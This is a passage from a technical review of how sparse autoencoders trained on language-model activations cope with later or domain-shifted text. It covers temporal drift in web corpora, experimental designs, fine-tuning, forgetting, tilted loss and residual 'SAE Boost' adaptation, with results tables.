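(The "temporal" SAEs that Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) propose in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* concern the order of tokens in a text, not dates.)

### What changes in later text

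Later web text contains new names and events, and it also changes in ways that affect almost every document. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum compared text from different years in three large collections, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which start in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. Documents became longer and easier to compress. The mix of topics and parts of speech moved further from that of 2013 almost every year.

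Some of this change comes from how the text was collected. All three collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which expanded its coverage in 2017. The number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu that year and tripled in the other two, and the mix of topics changed more sharply than in any other year. If an SAE does worse on pages from 2018 than on pages from 2016, the cause might be the different websites rather than the newer writing.

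Machine-written text is a more recent change. In the two collections that extend far enough, a detector's estimate of its share was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply. The other trends began years earlier, so machine-written text can't have started them, though it may have sped them up.

Human writing also changed. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested a machine-text detector trained on data from 2010. Its predictions for human writing drifted and became less accurate between 2010 and 2020, while its predictions for machine-written text stayed fairly stable.

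Changes in later text could cause both missing features and misaligned directions. Longer documents and new formatting affect a large share of tokens, so they could move the active subspace, whereas a new name is too rare to move it much. Someone studying how a model handles recent events should therefore test the autoencoder on text about those events instead of relying on average scores.

### How language models age

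There is much more evidence about how language models handle later text than about how SAEs do. According to *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), *Mind the Gap* found that models predict text less well the longer after their training period it was written. Using a larger model does not solve this alone. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that other researchers recovered only part of the lost performance across eight tasks by continuing training on newer text.

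Measuring this properly is harder than it looks, because text from one year can be easier to predict than text from another. Thomas, Block and Goldblum dealt with this by training a separate model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of each collection. They then computed an excess loss:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. Subtracting L(t, t), the loss of a model trained on text from year t, corrects for the difficulty of that year's text. The difference, called the excess loss, grew smoothly with the distance between the two years in all three collections. The researchers used only one random seed, but a smooth pattern across three collections is unlikely to be due to chance.

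Their tests of GPT-5.6 models show why the subtraction matters. The models scored higher on questions about later news articles, from 2007 to 2020, but lower on predicting citations in later scientific papers, from 2012 to 2025. Raw scores can therefore rise or fall with date for reasons unrelated to a cutoff. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) has the same difficulty with 254 puzzles posted after April 2026. It warns that a lower score could mean either that the models hadn't seen the puzzles in training or that puzzles had become harder.

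An experiment on social media posts is closer to the case of using an old SAE on a newer model. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) compared models trained for a task on older posts with models trained on posts from the test period. Training on posts from the test period improved scores for recognising names by an average of 3.5% in models whose pretraining covered that period and 3.8% in the others, so pretraining on the newer text made no clear difference to the gain. This suggests that a component trained on old text can become outdated even when the underlying model is up to date. The comparison with SAEs is loose, however, because these models learned from labelled examples and SAEs don't.

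Models that fit their training text closely may also degrade more on later text. On Amazon reviews, *Drift Happens* (2026) found that the models with the lowest error on reviews from the training period tended to have the largest increases in error on later ones. The error of recurrent networks rose by up to 0.128. A classifier built on DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained model with frozen weights, started with a higher error, but that error rose by only 0.043. If SAEs behave similarly, a wider dictionary might start with a lower error than a narrower one, but its advantage might shrink each year.

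### The FineWeb test

Lim and colleagues ran the main direct test of SAEs on later text. They trained SAEs and transcoders for GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText and for Pythia-1.4B on the Pile, then applied them to FineWeb, a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages.

FineWeb produced the smallest shift of the three settings, but the test doesn't isolate time, so this result doesn't show that SAEs age slowly.

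The first problem is that the text's dates are unclear. Lim and colleagues say that it postdates each model's cutoff, but not which crawls it came from. The crawls can't be inferred from the collection's name, since its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, includes some from as early as 2013. Even if the crawl dates were known, a page collected in 2024 may have been written in 2010. If many of the pages were old, the test would understate the effect of time.

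The source and filtering of the text also changed with the date. OpenWebText contains pages that Reddit users linked to, and the Pile mixes web pages with books, code and scientific papers. An SAE trained on either would face a distribution shift on FineWeb even if all the text came from the same month. This would make the effect of time look larger than it is, while the other problem would make it look smaller.

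Differences between sources can be as large as differences between years. Thomas, Block and Goldblum represented documents as vectors and compared the average vector for each year. Over the whole period, the drift within a single collection was about as large as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, and half the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. A test that changes both the source and the date can't show how much each contributed to the result.

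Lim and colleagues' measurements suggest that the source of the text may have mattered. At the layers where they trained the SAEs, the active subspace on FineWeb overlapped with the one on training text by 82% in GPT-2 but only 54% in Pythia. GPT-2 has the earlier cutoff, so if both tests used the same crawls and only time mattered, its activations should have shifted more. The Pile differs more from ordinary web pages than OpenWebText does, which could explain the larger shift in Pythia. This is weak evidence, because the two models also differ in size and in the layer measured.

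The test also can't separate the date of the SAE's training data from the date of the model's. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and OpenWebText is a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, so for both models, text later than the SAE's training data is also later than the model's. FineWeb is only one point of comparison, so the result can't show whether the loss grows with each year.

### A cleaner test

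As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how an SAE's performance changes with the date of the text while keeping the source fixed. The work on language models suggests how to do it:

1. Choose one source with reliable publication dates, such as a newspaper or a collection of scientific abstracts. Divide it by month, apply the same filter throughout, and take the same number of tokens and similar document lengths from each month. Remove later documents that repeat earlier ones. If the source is a web crawl, keep the set of websites fixed.
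2. Train SAEs on early months, and train others on later months for comparison. Use several random starts for each. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, trained ten classifiers on every period to reduce the influence of chance.
3. Test every SAE on every month. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) recommends such a full grid because results vary so much between periods that a single pair can mislead.
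4. Plot each SAE's error against the date of the text, with several samples from each month to show the spread. Draw the results for text past the model's cutoff as a separate line, and plot the model's own cross-entropy below them.

The excess loss carries over directly to SAEs. If E(s, t) is the error on month t of an SAE trained on month s, then

ΔE(s, t) = E(s, t) − E(t, t)

Suppose an SAE trained on text from January 2020 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained on text from that month and 36% on text from January 2024. Suppose also that an SAE trained on text from January 2024 leaves 34% unexplained on text from its own month. Then only two of the six percentage points of increase come from the old SAE being out of date. The other four arise because the model's activations on the newer text are harder to reconstruct.

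Those four points could arise because the later text is harder, or because the model handles text past its cutoff differently. Comparing two models with different cutoffs can separate these explanations, which is impossible with one model because all the text past its cutoff is also later. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) describes twelve models, each about the size of GPT-2 Small, trained from scratch on text with strict date limits. Their cutoffs range from 2011 to 2022.

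A researcher could take the models with cutoffs in 2015 and 2020 and train an SAE for each on the same text from 2013. Text from 2018 is past the cutoff of the first model but not the second. The effect of the cutoff on the SAE's error would be

[E₂₀₁₅(2018) − E₂₀₁₅(2014)] − [E₂₀₂₀(2018) − E₂₀₂₀(2014)]

where the subscript is the model's cutoff and the year in brackets is the date of the text. If the error rises by six points in the older model and four in the newer one, about two points are due to the cutoff. Comparing the rises matters because the two models have different activations, so one may be easier to reconstruct on text of any date. Repeating the comparison with other pairs would show whether the difference was a coincidence.

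Training the models from scratch is important here. Training a recent model further on old text is a way to imitate an old model with less compute, but the recent model has already been trained on the later text.

The researcher should also avoid fitting a straight line through the monthly results too early. Guan divided Reddit posts from 2013 to 2018 and Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2022 into short periods, trained classifiers on each, and used their weights to group the periods into phases. Classifiers did better on other periods from the same phase than on periods from a different phase, even when both were equally distant in time. The effect was weaker for Yelp, where the mix of ratings was more stable. If SAE performance also changes in phases, an SAE could work well for two years and then get worse within a few months, which a yearly average would hide.

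## Retraining and fine-tuning on the new text

The most direct way to adapt an SAE is to train it on the kind of text it will be used on. The user can start from random weights (retraining) or from the old SAE (fine-tuning), and must also choose the text, how much of it to use and the loss to minimise. These choices determine how well the SAE does on the new text, how much worse it gets on the old text and whether the old feature labels still apply.

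### Retraining on medical questions

An SAE's dictionary has a fixed number of features, and after training on web text, most of them may represent things that matter little in a given field. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested whether training only on medical text makes better use of the features. They collected about 195,000 medical questions with answers, roughly 50 million tokens, and trained JumpReLU SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million features from scratch on layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They compared these with Gemma Scope, the public SAEs that Google trained on broad text for the same models.

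The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every L0. They also did better on loss recovered, which rescales the cross-entropy change:

loss recovered = 1 − (CE(x̂) − CE(x)) / (CE(0) − CE(x))

CE(0) is the model's loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0.

The medical SAEs had features for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and the catalase test, which distinguishes species of bacteria. O'Neill and colleagues also list Gemma Scope features for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". Every label in both lists predicted its feature's activity well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.9. The Gemma Scope features were therefore just as easy to label, but they were less relevant to medicine.

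Some of the gain may come from the format of the text. About 183,000 of the examples are multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues gave all the examples a uniform layout so that the SAE would need fewer features for structure. This gives their SAEs an advantage over Gemma Scope that is unrelated to medicine and might disappear on hospital notes. The label scores are also based almost entirely on training text, because the researchers trained on 49 million tokens of the collection and drew the scored passages from 49 million tokens of the same collection.

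They also tried to predict each SAE's error, x − x̂, from the activation x with a linear map. Gemma Scope's errors were easier to predict, which they interpret as a sign that it had missed more features. But an SAE that always outputs zeros has an error equal to x, which a linear map predicts perfectly. A worse SAE can therefore have a more predictable error just because it reconstructs less of x, so the result adds little evidence beyond the difference in explained variance.

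*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar benefit from retraining for images. CLIP represents images and text in a common space, and LoRA adapts a model to a task by training a small set of added weights. A generic SAE became less reliable on the adapted model as the images became less like those in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. An SAE trained on the adapted model's activations in the new domain recovered much of the lost reliability. Both the model and the images had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change made retraining necessary.

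An earlier study of CLIP, *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, found less need for new features. Existing concepts explained most of the gains from adaptation, and their activations changed only slightly. However, it studied prompt-based adaptation, which usually leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### What happens to the feature labels

After retraining, feature 5,000 in the new SAE is unrelated to feature 5,000 in the old one. The user must either label the whole dictionary again or work out which new features correspond to which old ones. Many features will have no counterpart, even when both SAEs are trained on the same text.

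In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

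Only 42% of the features were shared. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the similarity between the two features was 0.10. A user who relies on a feature like the first could lose it just by retraining from a different random start.

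The effect on reconstruction may be much smaller. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that vary between random starts contribute little to reconstruction, and that groups of them span similar subspaces each time. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct the activations about equally well using different features, but this does not make labels written for one SAE apply to the other.

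Fine-tuning has an advantage over retraining from scratch because each feature keeps its number and starts from its old direction, but the feature's meaning may still change. Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned their whole Qwen SAE on UN debates, then copied only the 1,024 features that had changed most into the original SAE. This raised explained variance on the debates from 0.693 to 0.703, compared with 0.850 for the fully fine-tuned SAE. Most of the improvement therefore depended on changes elsewhere in the dictionary, so rechecking only the labels of the features that changed most would not be enough.

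### Finding text to fine-tune on

A user may have only a few pages of relevant text. Muhamed and colleagues showed how to turn a small sample into enough text for fine-tuning:

1. They took 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a seed. This would fill little more than two training batches.
2. They searched OpenWebText, the general SAE's own training text, for passages relevant to the seed and kept 13.9 million tokens.
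3. They took a general SAE for Gemma 2B with 16,384 features and continued training it on these passages for 1,000 steps, using the usual reconstruction error and L1 penalty. With 4,096 tokens per step, this comes to about 4.1 million tokens, less than a third of what they had retrieved.
4. They compared the result with the same SAE fine-tuned on the whole of OpenWebText.

For the search, they tried three methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the seed, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for length. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to represent the seed and each passage as vectors, then ranks the passages by cosine similarity, so it can find a relevant passage that uses different words. TracIn compares gradients:

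TracIn(z, z′) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

Here z is a passage, z′ is the seed and ∇L is the gradient of the SAE's loss. A small training step of size η on the passage reduces the loss on the seed by about η times this score. Muhamed and colleagues used TracIn only for the final ranking, after BM25 or dense retrieval had cut the collection to 1% of its original size.

The SAEs were tested on physics papers and on physics questions written as instructions, by measuring the model's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy) when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations. On the papers, TracIn did slightly better than dense retrieval alone, which did better than BM25. Fine-tuning on all of OpenWebText did worst. On toxic text, dense retrieval also beat BM25 and TracIn added only a marginal gain, so dense retrieval alone is a reasonable default.

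BM25 did reasonably well on the papers but much worse on the instruction-style questions. Training repeatedly on the seed itself improved results on the papers but worsened them on the questions. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that repeated training fits the SAE to the seed's structure or template. A test set in a different format can reveal this problem and would be a useful check on the medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues.

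Better reconstruction did not make the features easier to label. Muhamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write labels and then use them to predict which physics passages would activate each feature. The labels for the SAE fine-tuned on retrieved text were no more accurate than those for the SAE fine-tuned on all of OpenWebText.

### A test on biased biographies

Muhamed and colleagues then tested whether a fine-tuned SAE is more useful for a practical task. They used Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies, to train a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M. The training examples were all either male professors or female nurses, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. They tried to correct this by removing the SAE features that carry information about gender.

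To adapt the SAEs, the researchers used five biographies as a seed to retrieve 8 million tokens from the Pile, then fine-tuned general SAEs on this text at every layer. They repeated the experiment after cutting the general SAEs from 32,768 features to the first 4,096, to imitate a dictionary missing many features. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The worst group is whichever of these four had the lowest accuracy.

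| SAEs used | Accuracy | Worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% | – |
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, 4,096 features | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned, 4,096 features | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With the full dictionaries, fine-tuning raised accuracy in the worst group by 12.5 percentage points, but the gain shrank to half a point when Muhamed and colleagues retrained the classifier after removing the features. Retraining needs no data beyond the original biased examples, so a user would have little reason to skip it. The gain from fine-tuning was much larger with the small dictionaries, at 31.4 points even after retraining.

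These figures are probably higher than a user would get in practice. Muhamed and colleagues chose which features to remove by measuring their effect on the balanced set, which someone with only biased examples couldn't do. They also didn't compare the result with SAEs fine-tuned on 8 million random tokens from the Pile, so some of the gain may come from longer training rather than more relevant text.

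### Training on the model's own text

The language model itself can also supply the training text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues suggest that text the model can't handle well leads to unreliable features, and that text written by the model avoids this. They had each model generate around 100 million tokens or more from an empty prompt. They then trained two Top-K SAEs from different random starts on each type of text and measured the share of features whose decoder directions matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

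For Pythia-2.8B, the two SAEs shared 29% of their features when trained on the model's own text and between 13% and 22% when trained on three sets of instructions. This fits the hypothesis, because Pythia has had no instruction training. The evidence from Pythia-1.4B is weaker, because the SAEs shared 71% of their features on the model's own text and on two of the instruction sets, and 61% on the third.

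The results were less favourable when Cho and colleagues compared the models' own text with web text:

| Model | Model's own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Text generated by the models themselves gave the least stable features in four of the five models. The paper states that this held for all five, but in GPT-2 the figure for FineWeb is slightly lower. Each number comes from a single pair of SAEs, so the smallest differences mean little, but the results don't suggest that generated text makes features more stable than web text does.

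Cho and colleagues explain that web text is varied and already familiar to these models. The generated text may also be too narrow. In the text generated by Gemma, for example, only 0.4% of the model's vocabulary appeared as the first token. The researchers suggest raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

SAEs trained on the models' own text did better on other measurements. Classifiers that used their output were the most accurate in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task. Features that activated on more than 10% of random token sequences, which Cho and colleagues call fake features, were rarer in these SAEs for five of seven models.

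A more basic problem with using this method for a specialised domain is that a model starting from an empty prompt will rarely write Polish contracts or organic chemistry, so the SAE will train on little text from the domain. Starting the generation with passages from the domain might help, but the *FaithfulSAE* experiments don't test this. Cho and colleagues see more promise for generative models in fields such as biology and robotics, where real data can be expensive to produce.

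### How much text an SAE needs

A small collection of text may be enough for good reconstruction but not for reproducible features. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens of FineWeb with SAEs trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2 2B, they used both ReLU SAEs and batch Top-K SAEs, which fix the average number of active features over a batch. Loss recovered for the batch Top-K SAEs was only 0.007 lower with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and 0.002 lower with 25 million or 50 million.

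These differences in loss recovered are larger than they look, because replacing an activation with zeros can greatly increase the model's loss. If doing so adds 10 to the cross-entropy loss, a difference of 0.007 in loss recovered is a difference of 0.07 in cross-entropy. Even so, the SAEs trained on 25 million tokens came close to the full-size ones with a twentieth of the data.

The features themselves converged much more slowly. Using the same criterion as Paulo and Belrose, Ghosh and colleagues counted the features that each SAE shared with the one trained on 500 million tokens:

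| Model and type of SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, batch Top-K | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, batch Top-K | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, batch Top-K | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

A looser match is weak evidence that two features have the same meaning. In one pair with similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the small run responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while the matched feature responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. A user who carries labels over to a retrained SAE should therefore require high similarity and check some labels against new passages.

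Even two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens wouldn't share all their features if they started from different random weights, and the table doesn't include that comparison. The small and large runs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely otherwise. If the starting weights were the same, small and large runs with different starting weights would probably agree even less than those in the table.

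It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from seeing more data. Ghosh and colleagues state that they used each activation once and kept the number of training steps fixed, but these can't both be true when the batch size is the same. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, shorter training could account for some of the difference.

These budgets don't translate directly into the size of a document collection. Ghosh and colleagues obtained 5 million activations by keeping 1% of those from about 500 million tokens of web text. The activations from a collection of only 5 million tokens probably contain less information, because they come from far fewer documents and neighbouring tokens resemble each other. But a narrow field has fewer concepts to learn than the web. The safest approach is to train on increasing amounts of the new text and see when the score on held-out documents stops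 improving.

If there is more text than the user can train on, random selection works best for reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with a method that repeatedly picks the activation furthest from those already chosen. That method tends to pick unusually long activation vectors, and the SAEs trained on its selections recovered less of the model's loss, but their features were easier to label in 79% of the comparisons.

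### Giving difficult examples more weight

The usual loss is an average, so training can neglect a rare concept if this slightly improves the reconstruction of common ones. Tilted risk gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Muhamed and colleagues replace the average over a batch of N examples with

L_t = (1/t) log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

where Lᵢ is the ordinary SAE loss on example i and t is the tilt. As t approaches zero, L_t approaches the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch.

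Suppose a batch has losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average loss is 2. With a tilt of 1, the exponentials of the losses are 2.72, 2.72, 2.72 and 148.41. Their average is 39.14, and the logarithm of that average gives a tilted loss of 3.67. The gradient weights each example by its share of the sum of exponentials, so the example with a loss of 5 gets 95% of the weight instead of 25%.

Training on the tilted loss can favour updates that raise the average loss. For example, suppose an update lowers the largest of four losses from 5 to 4 but raises the other three from 1 to 1.5. The average would rise from 2 to 2.13, but the tilted loss would fall from 3.67 to 2.83.

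Muhamed and colleagues first tried this on a tiny language model trained on children's stories, using an SAE with 64 features and a tilt of a billion, which in effect minimises the largest loss. Compared with ordinary training, the largest error and the error on rare tokens fell, while the average error rose slightly. When they fine-tuned the physics SAE with a tilt, a greater share of its features represented rare tokens, and its labels predicted activations better than those of the untilted version or the one fine-tuned on all of OpenWebText.

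The tilted features were broader, which may explain why they were easier to label. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the SAE detects more rare concepts but gives less precise control over each one. At the usual values of L0, perplexity was about the same with or without the tilt, but at very high or low values the tilted SAEs could have a higher average loss or many inactive features.

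A tilt's effect also depends on the scale of the activations, because doubling every activation quadruples the squared error. A tilt that works for one model may be far too strong for another. The method can't distinguish a rare concept from a corrupted page or a massive activation, so it helps to look at the examples with the highest losses before training the SAE to concentrate on them.

### Forgetting

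None of these losses preserves the SAE's performance on text outside the new training set. Koriagin and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning all the weights of their Qwen SAE on 1 billion tokens from each of three domains. The original SAE had an explained variance of 0.719 on general text, with 50 active features per token.

| New text | Explained variance on new text, before | Explained variance on new text, after | Explained variance on general text, after | L0 on general text, after |
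|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.850 | 0.515 | 81 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.837 | 0.448 | 95 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.829 | 0.517 | 66 |

Fine-tuning an SAE on UN debates raised its explained variance on them to 0.850 but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. The SAE fine-tuned on chemistry reconstructed general text about as poorly as the original had reconstructed Russian. All three fine-tuned SAEs used more features on general text than the original did, so the decline didn't result from a shortage of active features.

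The size of the shift didn't predict the amount of forgetting. The original SAE handled UN debates almost as well as web pages, yet fine-tuning on the debates caused as much forgetting as fine-tuning on Russian. Users therefore can't assume that fine-tuning is safe just because the new text looks similar to the old.

The damage could have two causes. Many features are active on both kinds of text, and training on UN debates can move them in directions that suit only the debates. The thresholds may also no longer suit general text. Koriagin and colleagues set them on each SAE's own training text, where 50 features per token remained active after fine-tuning. On general text, the same thresholds left 66 to 95 active. The researchers report only explained variance and L0 for these SAEs, so it is unclear how much the forgetting would affect the model's predictions.

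Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned on 4.1 million tokens, about 1/240 of what Koriagin and colleagues used, and took the passages from the SAE's original training text. The smaller amount of text and its source should both limit forgetting, but their main tests were on physics text, so they don't measure by how much.

Forgetting matters a great deal when one SAE has to monitor a mixed stream of prompts or when the aim is to compare the same features across domains, but it matters little to someone who analyses only the new text or keeps the old SAE for the old text.

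### Mixing in general text

The standard remedy is to include some general text in the fine-tuning data. If a share α of the training text is new, the SAE minimises

α × (average loss on new text) + (1 − α) × (average loss on general text)

Suppose a change to the dictionary would lower the loss on new text by 0.10 and raise it on general text by 0.15. Training would move the dictionary towards this change only if new text made up more than 60% of the training data, because only then would the change lower the overall loss. With 50% new text, the overall loss would rise by 0.025, and with 80% it would fall by 0.05.

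Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data therefore lets the user control how much the SAE forgets, but learning the new text still competes with retaining the old, because the same number of features has to cover more text. The user also needs general text similar to the SAE's original training data, which may be hard to find if the developer never released that data. Even if explained variance on general text stays the same, individual features can change meaning, so their labels still need checking.

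Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs with several mixtures and training lengths and plotted explained variance on UN debates against explained variance on general text. They don't give the values in a table, but in the plot, boosting comes closer than any of these fine-tuned SAEs to doing well on both kinds of text. Boosting also needs no general text for training.

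## Adding features trained on the reconstruction error

Boosting leaves the old SAE unchanged and trains a second, smaller SAE to predict the first one's reconstruction error. This avoids the competition between old and new text. Koriagin and colleagues call their version SAE Boost and the second network a residual SAE.

### How SAE Boost works

The method has four steps:

1. Freeze the old SAE and run the language model on text from the new domain.
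2. For each activation x, compute the old SAE's reconstruction x̂ and its error, e = x − x̂.
3. Train the residual SAE to predict this error from x.
4. Add the two outputs to get the final reconstruction, x̂ + ê.

If U is the residual SAE's encoder, V its decoder and c its encoder bias, then

ê = V σ(U x + c)

and training minimises the usual loss with a different target:

L = ‖e − ê‖² + λ S(z)

Here z is the list of the new features' strengths.

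The residual SAE has no decoder bias. A bias would add the same vector to every reconstruction, including those of general text that needs no correction. Without one, ê is exactly zero whenever no new feature is active. But a feature then has to supply anything common to all the new text, such as a constant offset in Russian activations.

The three-feature dictionary from the first section shows why the error is a better target than the activation. It reconstructed x = (4, −3) as (4, 0), so the error e is (0, −3). A residual SAE could learn one feature with direction (0, −1) and strength 3, and the two outputs would then sum to exactly x. The new feature would stay off for the familiar activation (3, 4).

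An SAE trained separately on activations like (4, −3) might instead learn the direction (0.8, −0.6) and reconstruct them perfectly by itself. Adding its output to the old SAE's would give (8, −3), because both SAEs supply the first number. The squared error would be 16, compared with 9 for the old SAE alone.

In the same example, if the model represents a concept along (0.8, −0.6), the residual SAE learns only the difference between that direction and the old SAE's reconstruction of it. This is a drawback of boosting, because removing the concept from the model's activations would require an old feature as well as the new one.

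### An earlier comparison on textbooks

The idea is older than SAE Boost. A forum post from 2024 compared three ways to adapt a general SAE for Gemma 2B to textbooks in a single subject, such as high-school biology or college mathematics:

- fine-tuning the general SAE
- training a small SAE directly on the textbooks
- training a small SAE on the general SAE's errors.

The first two did slightly better at preserving the model's predictions on the textbooks. The error-trained SAE's features were rarer in web text and less similar to the general SAE's. Two people also rated explanations of 100 random features from each small SAE for how specific they were to mathematics, without knowing which SAE a feature came from. The error-trained features scored higher on average, and a repeat with biology gave similar results.

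Fine-tuning barely changed the encoder, so the features were active on the same passages as before and kept their old interpretations. But the fine-tuning used only 1 million to 10 million tokens per subject, so the result may not hold with the billion tokens that Koriagin and colleagues used.

The post's author calls the error-trained version a "specialized SAE". Muhamed and colleagues use the same name for a general SAE fine-tuned on retrieved text, so a result for a "specialized SAE" may be about either method.

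### The theory of boosting

In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) study boosting with any number of SAEs. They prove that adding the outputs of several SAEs is equivalent to joining their dictionaries and their lists of feature strengths. People can therefore still interpret a boosted SAE one feature at a time.

They then split the expected error on an activation into two parts. If g(x) is the combined reconstruction and E is the average over random training runs,

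E‖x − g(x)‖² = ‖x − E g(x)‖² + E‖g(x) − E g(x)‖²

The first part is the bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over all possible runs. The second is the variance between runs. Averaging J SAEs with different random starts divides the variance by J but doesn't change the bias. Boosting targets the bias. As the number of SAEs grows,

bias ≤ ε_I + ε_G

where ε_I limits the error left on the training activations and ε_G limits the extra error on other activations.

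This bound follows almost immediately from the assumption that both limits exist, as Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that the assumption behind ε_G can fail under distribution shift. The theory therefore supports boosting on text like the residual SAE's training text, but it doesn't guarantee that reconstruction of the old text won't get worse. It also concerns many rounds of boosting, whereas SAE Boost uses one.

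Eight boosted SAEs for Gemma 2 2B together explained 99.5% of the variance, compared with 94.8% for a single SAE with the same total number of features and a similar L0. The SAEs were trained and tested on the same kind of text, so this is evidence for boosting in general rather than for using it to adapt SAEs to new kinds of text.

They also found signs that boosting spreads concepts over several features. They trained classifiers on SAE features for four tasks, such as identifying a programming language from source code. Boosted SAEs beat averaged SAEs on only one task when the classifiers used a single feature, but had higher mean accuracy on all four when they used two.

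In their boosting, each later SAE takes the remaining error as input instead of x, so the SAEs must run one after another. In SAE Boost, both SAEs take x as input and can run at the same time. Once their thresholds are fixed, the two SAEs are equivalent to one wider JumpReLU SAE.

### Gains on chemistry, Russian and UN debates

Koriagin and colleagues trained a residual SAE with 1,024 features for each domain, using 1 billion tokens. They allowed an average of 5 new features per token, compared with 50 in the original Qwen SAE. The table shows how much the new features helped. The fourth column is the share of the previously unexplained variance they explained.

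| SAE and text | Explained variance, before | Explained variance, after | Share of the gap closed | Fall in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 34% | 0.168 |
| Qwen, Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 50% | 2.656 |
| Qwen, UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 26% | 0.185 |
| Llama, chemistry | 0.551 | 0.702 | 34% | 0.213 |
| Llama, Russian | 0.657 | 0.713 | 16% | 0.127 |
| Llama, UN debates | 0.668 | 0.756 | 27% | 0.110 |

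Boosting helped most where the original SAE did worst. Across the seven languages tested with Qwen, explained variance ranged from 0.348 to 0.568 before boosting and from 0.695 to 0.748 afterwards. The boosted SAE explained Russian about as well as the original explained general English text.

Performance on general text barely changed. Explained variance changed by at most 0.004 and cross-entropy by at most 0.014 in either model. The Qwen SAE still used 50 or 51 features per token, so the new features were almost never active on general text. The fixed thresholds are probably essential for this, because a strict Top-K rule would activate five new features on every token.

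The 1,024 added features can make up for much of the loss on Russian. With 5 active at a time, each is active on about one token in 205 on average, so they must mostly represent common patterns in the domain. Under the rule that Templeton and colleagues found, a dictionary of this size would have an even chance of covering a concept that appears once in about 1,000 tokens. The boosted SAE can therefore reconstruct Russian well on average and still lack features for most of the rarer concepts in Russian texts.

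Allowing more active features helped only a little. On UN debates, raising the number of new features per token from 5 to 50 increased explained variance from 0.774 to 0.798, while total L0 rose from 61 to 106. The new features also began to activate on general text, where L0 rose from 50 to 72. Full fine-tuning reached an explained variance of 0.850 on the debates with only 50 active features, so keeping the old dictionary fixed makes reconstruction of the new text worse.

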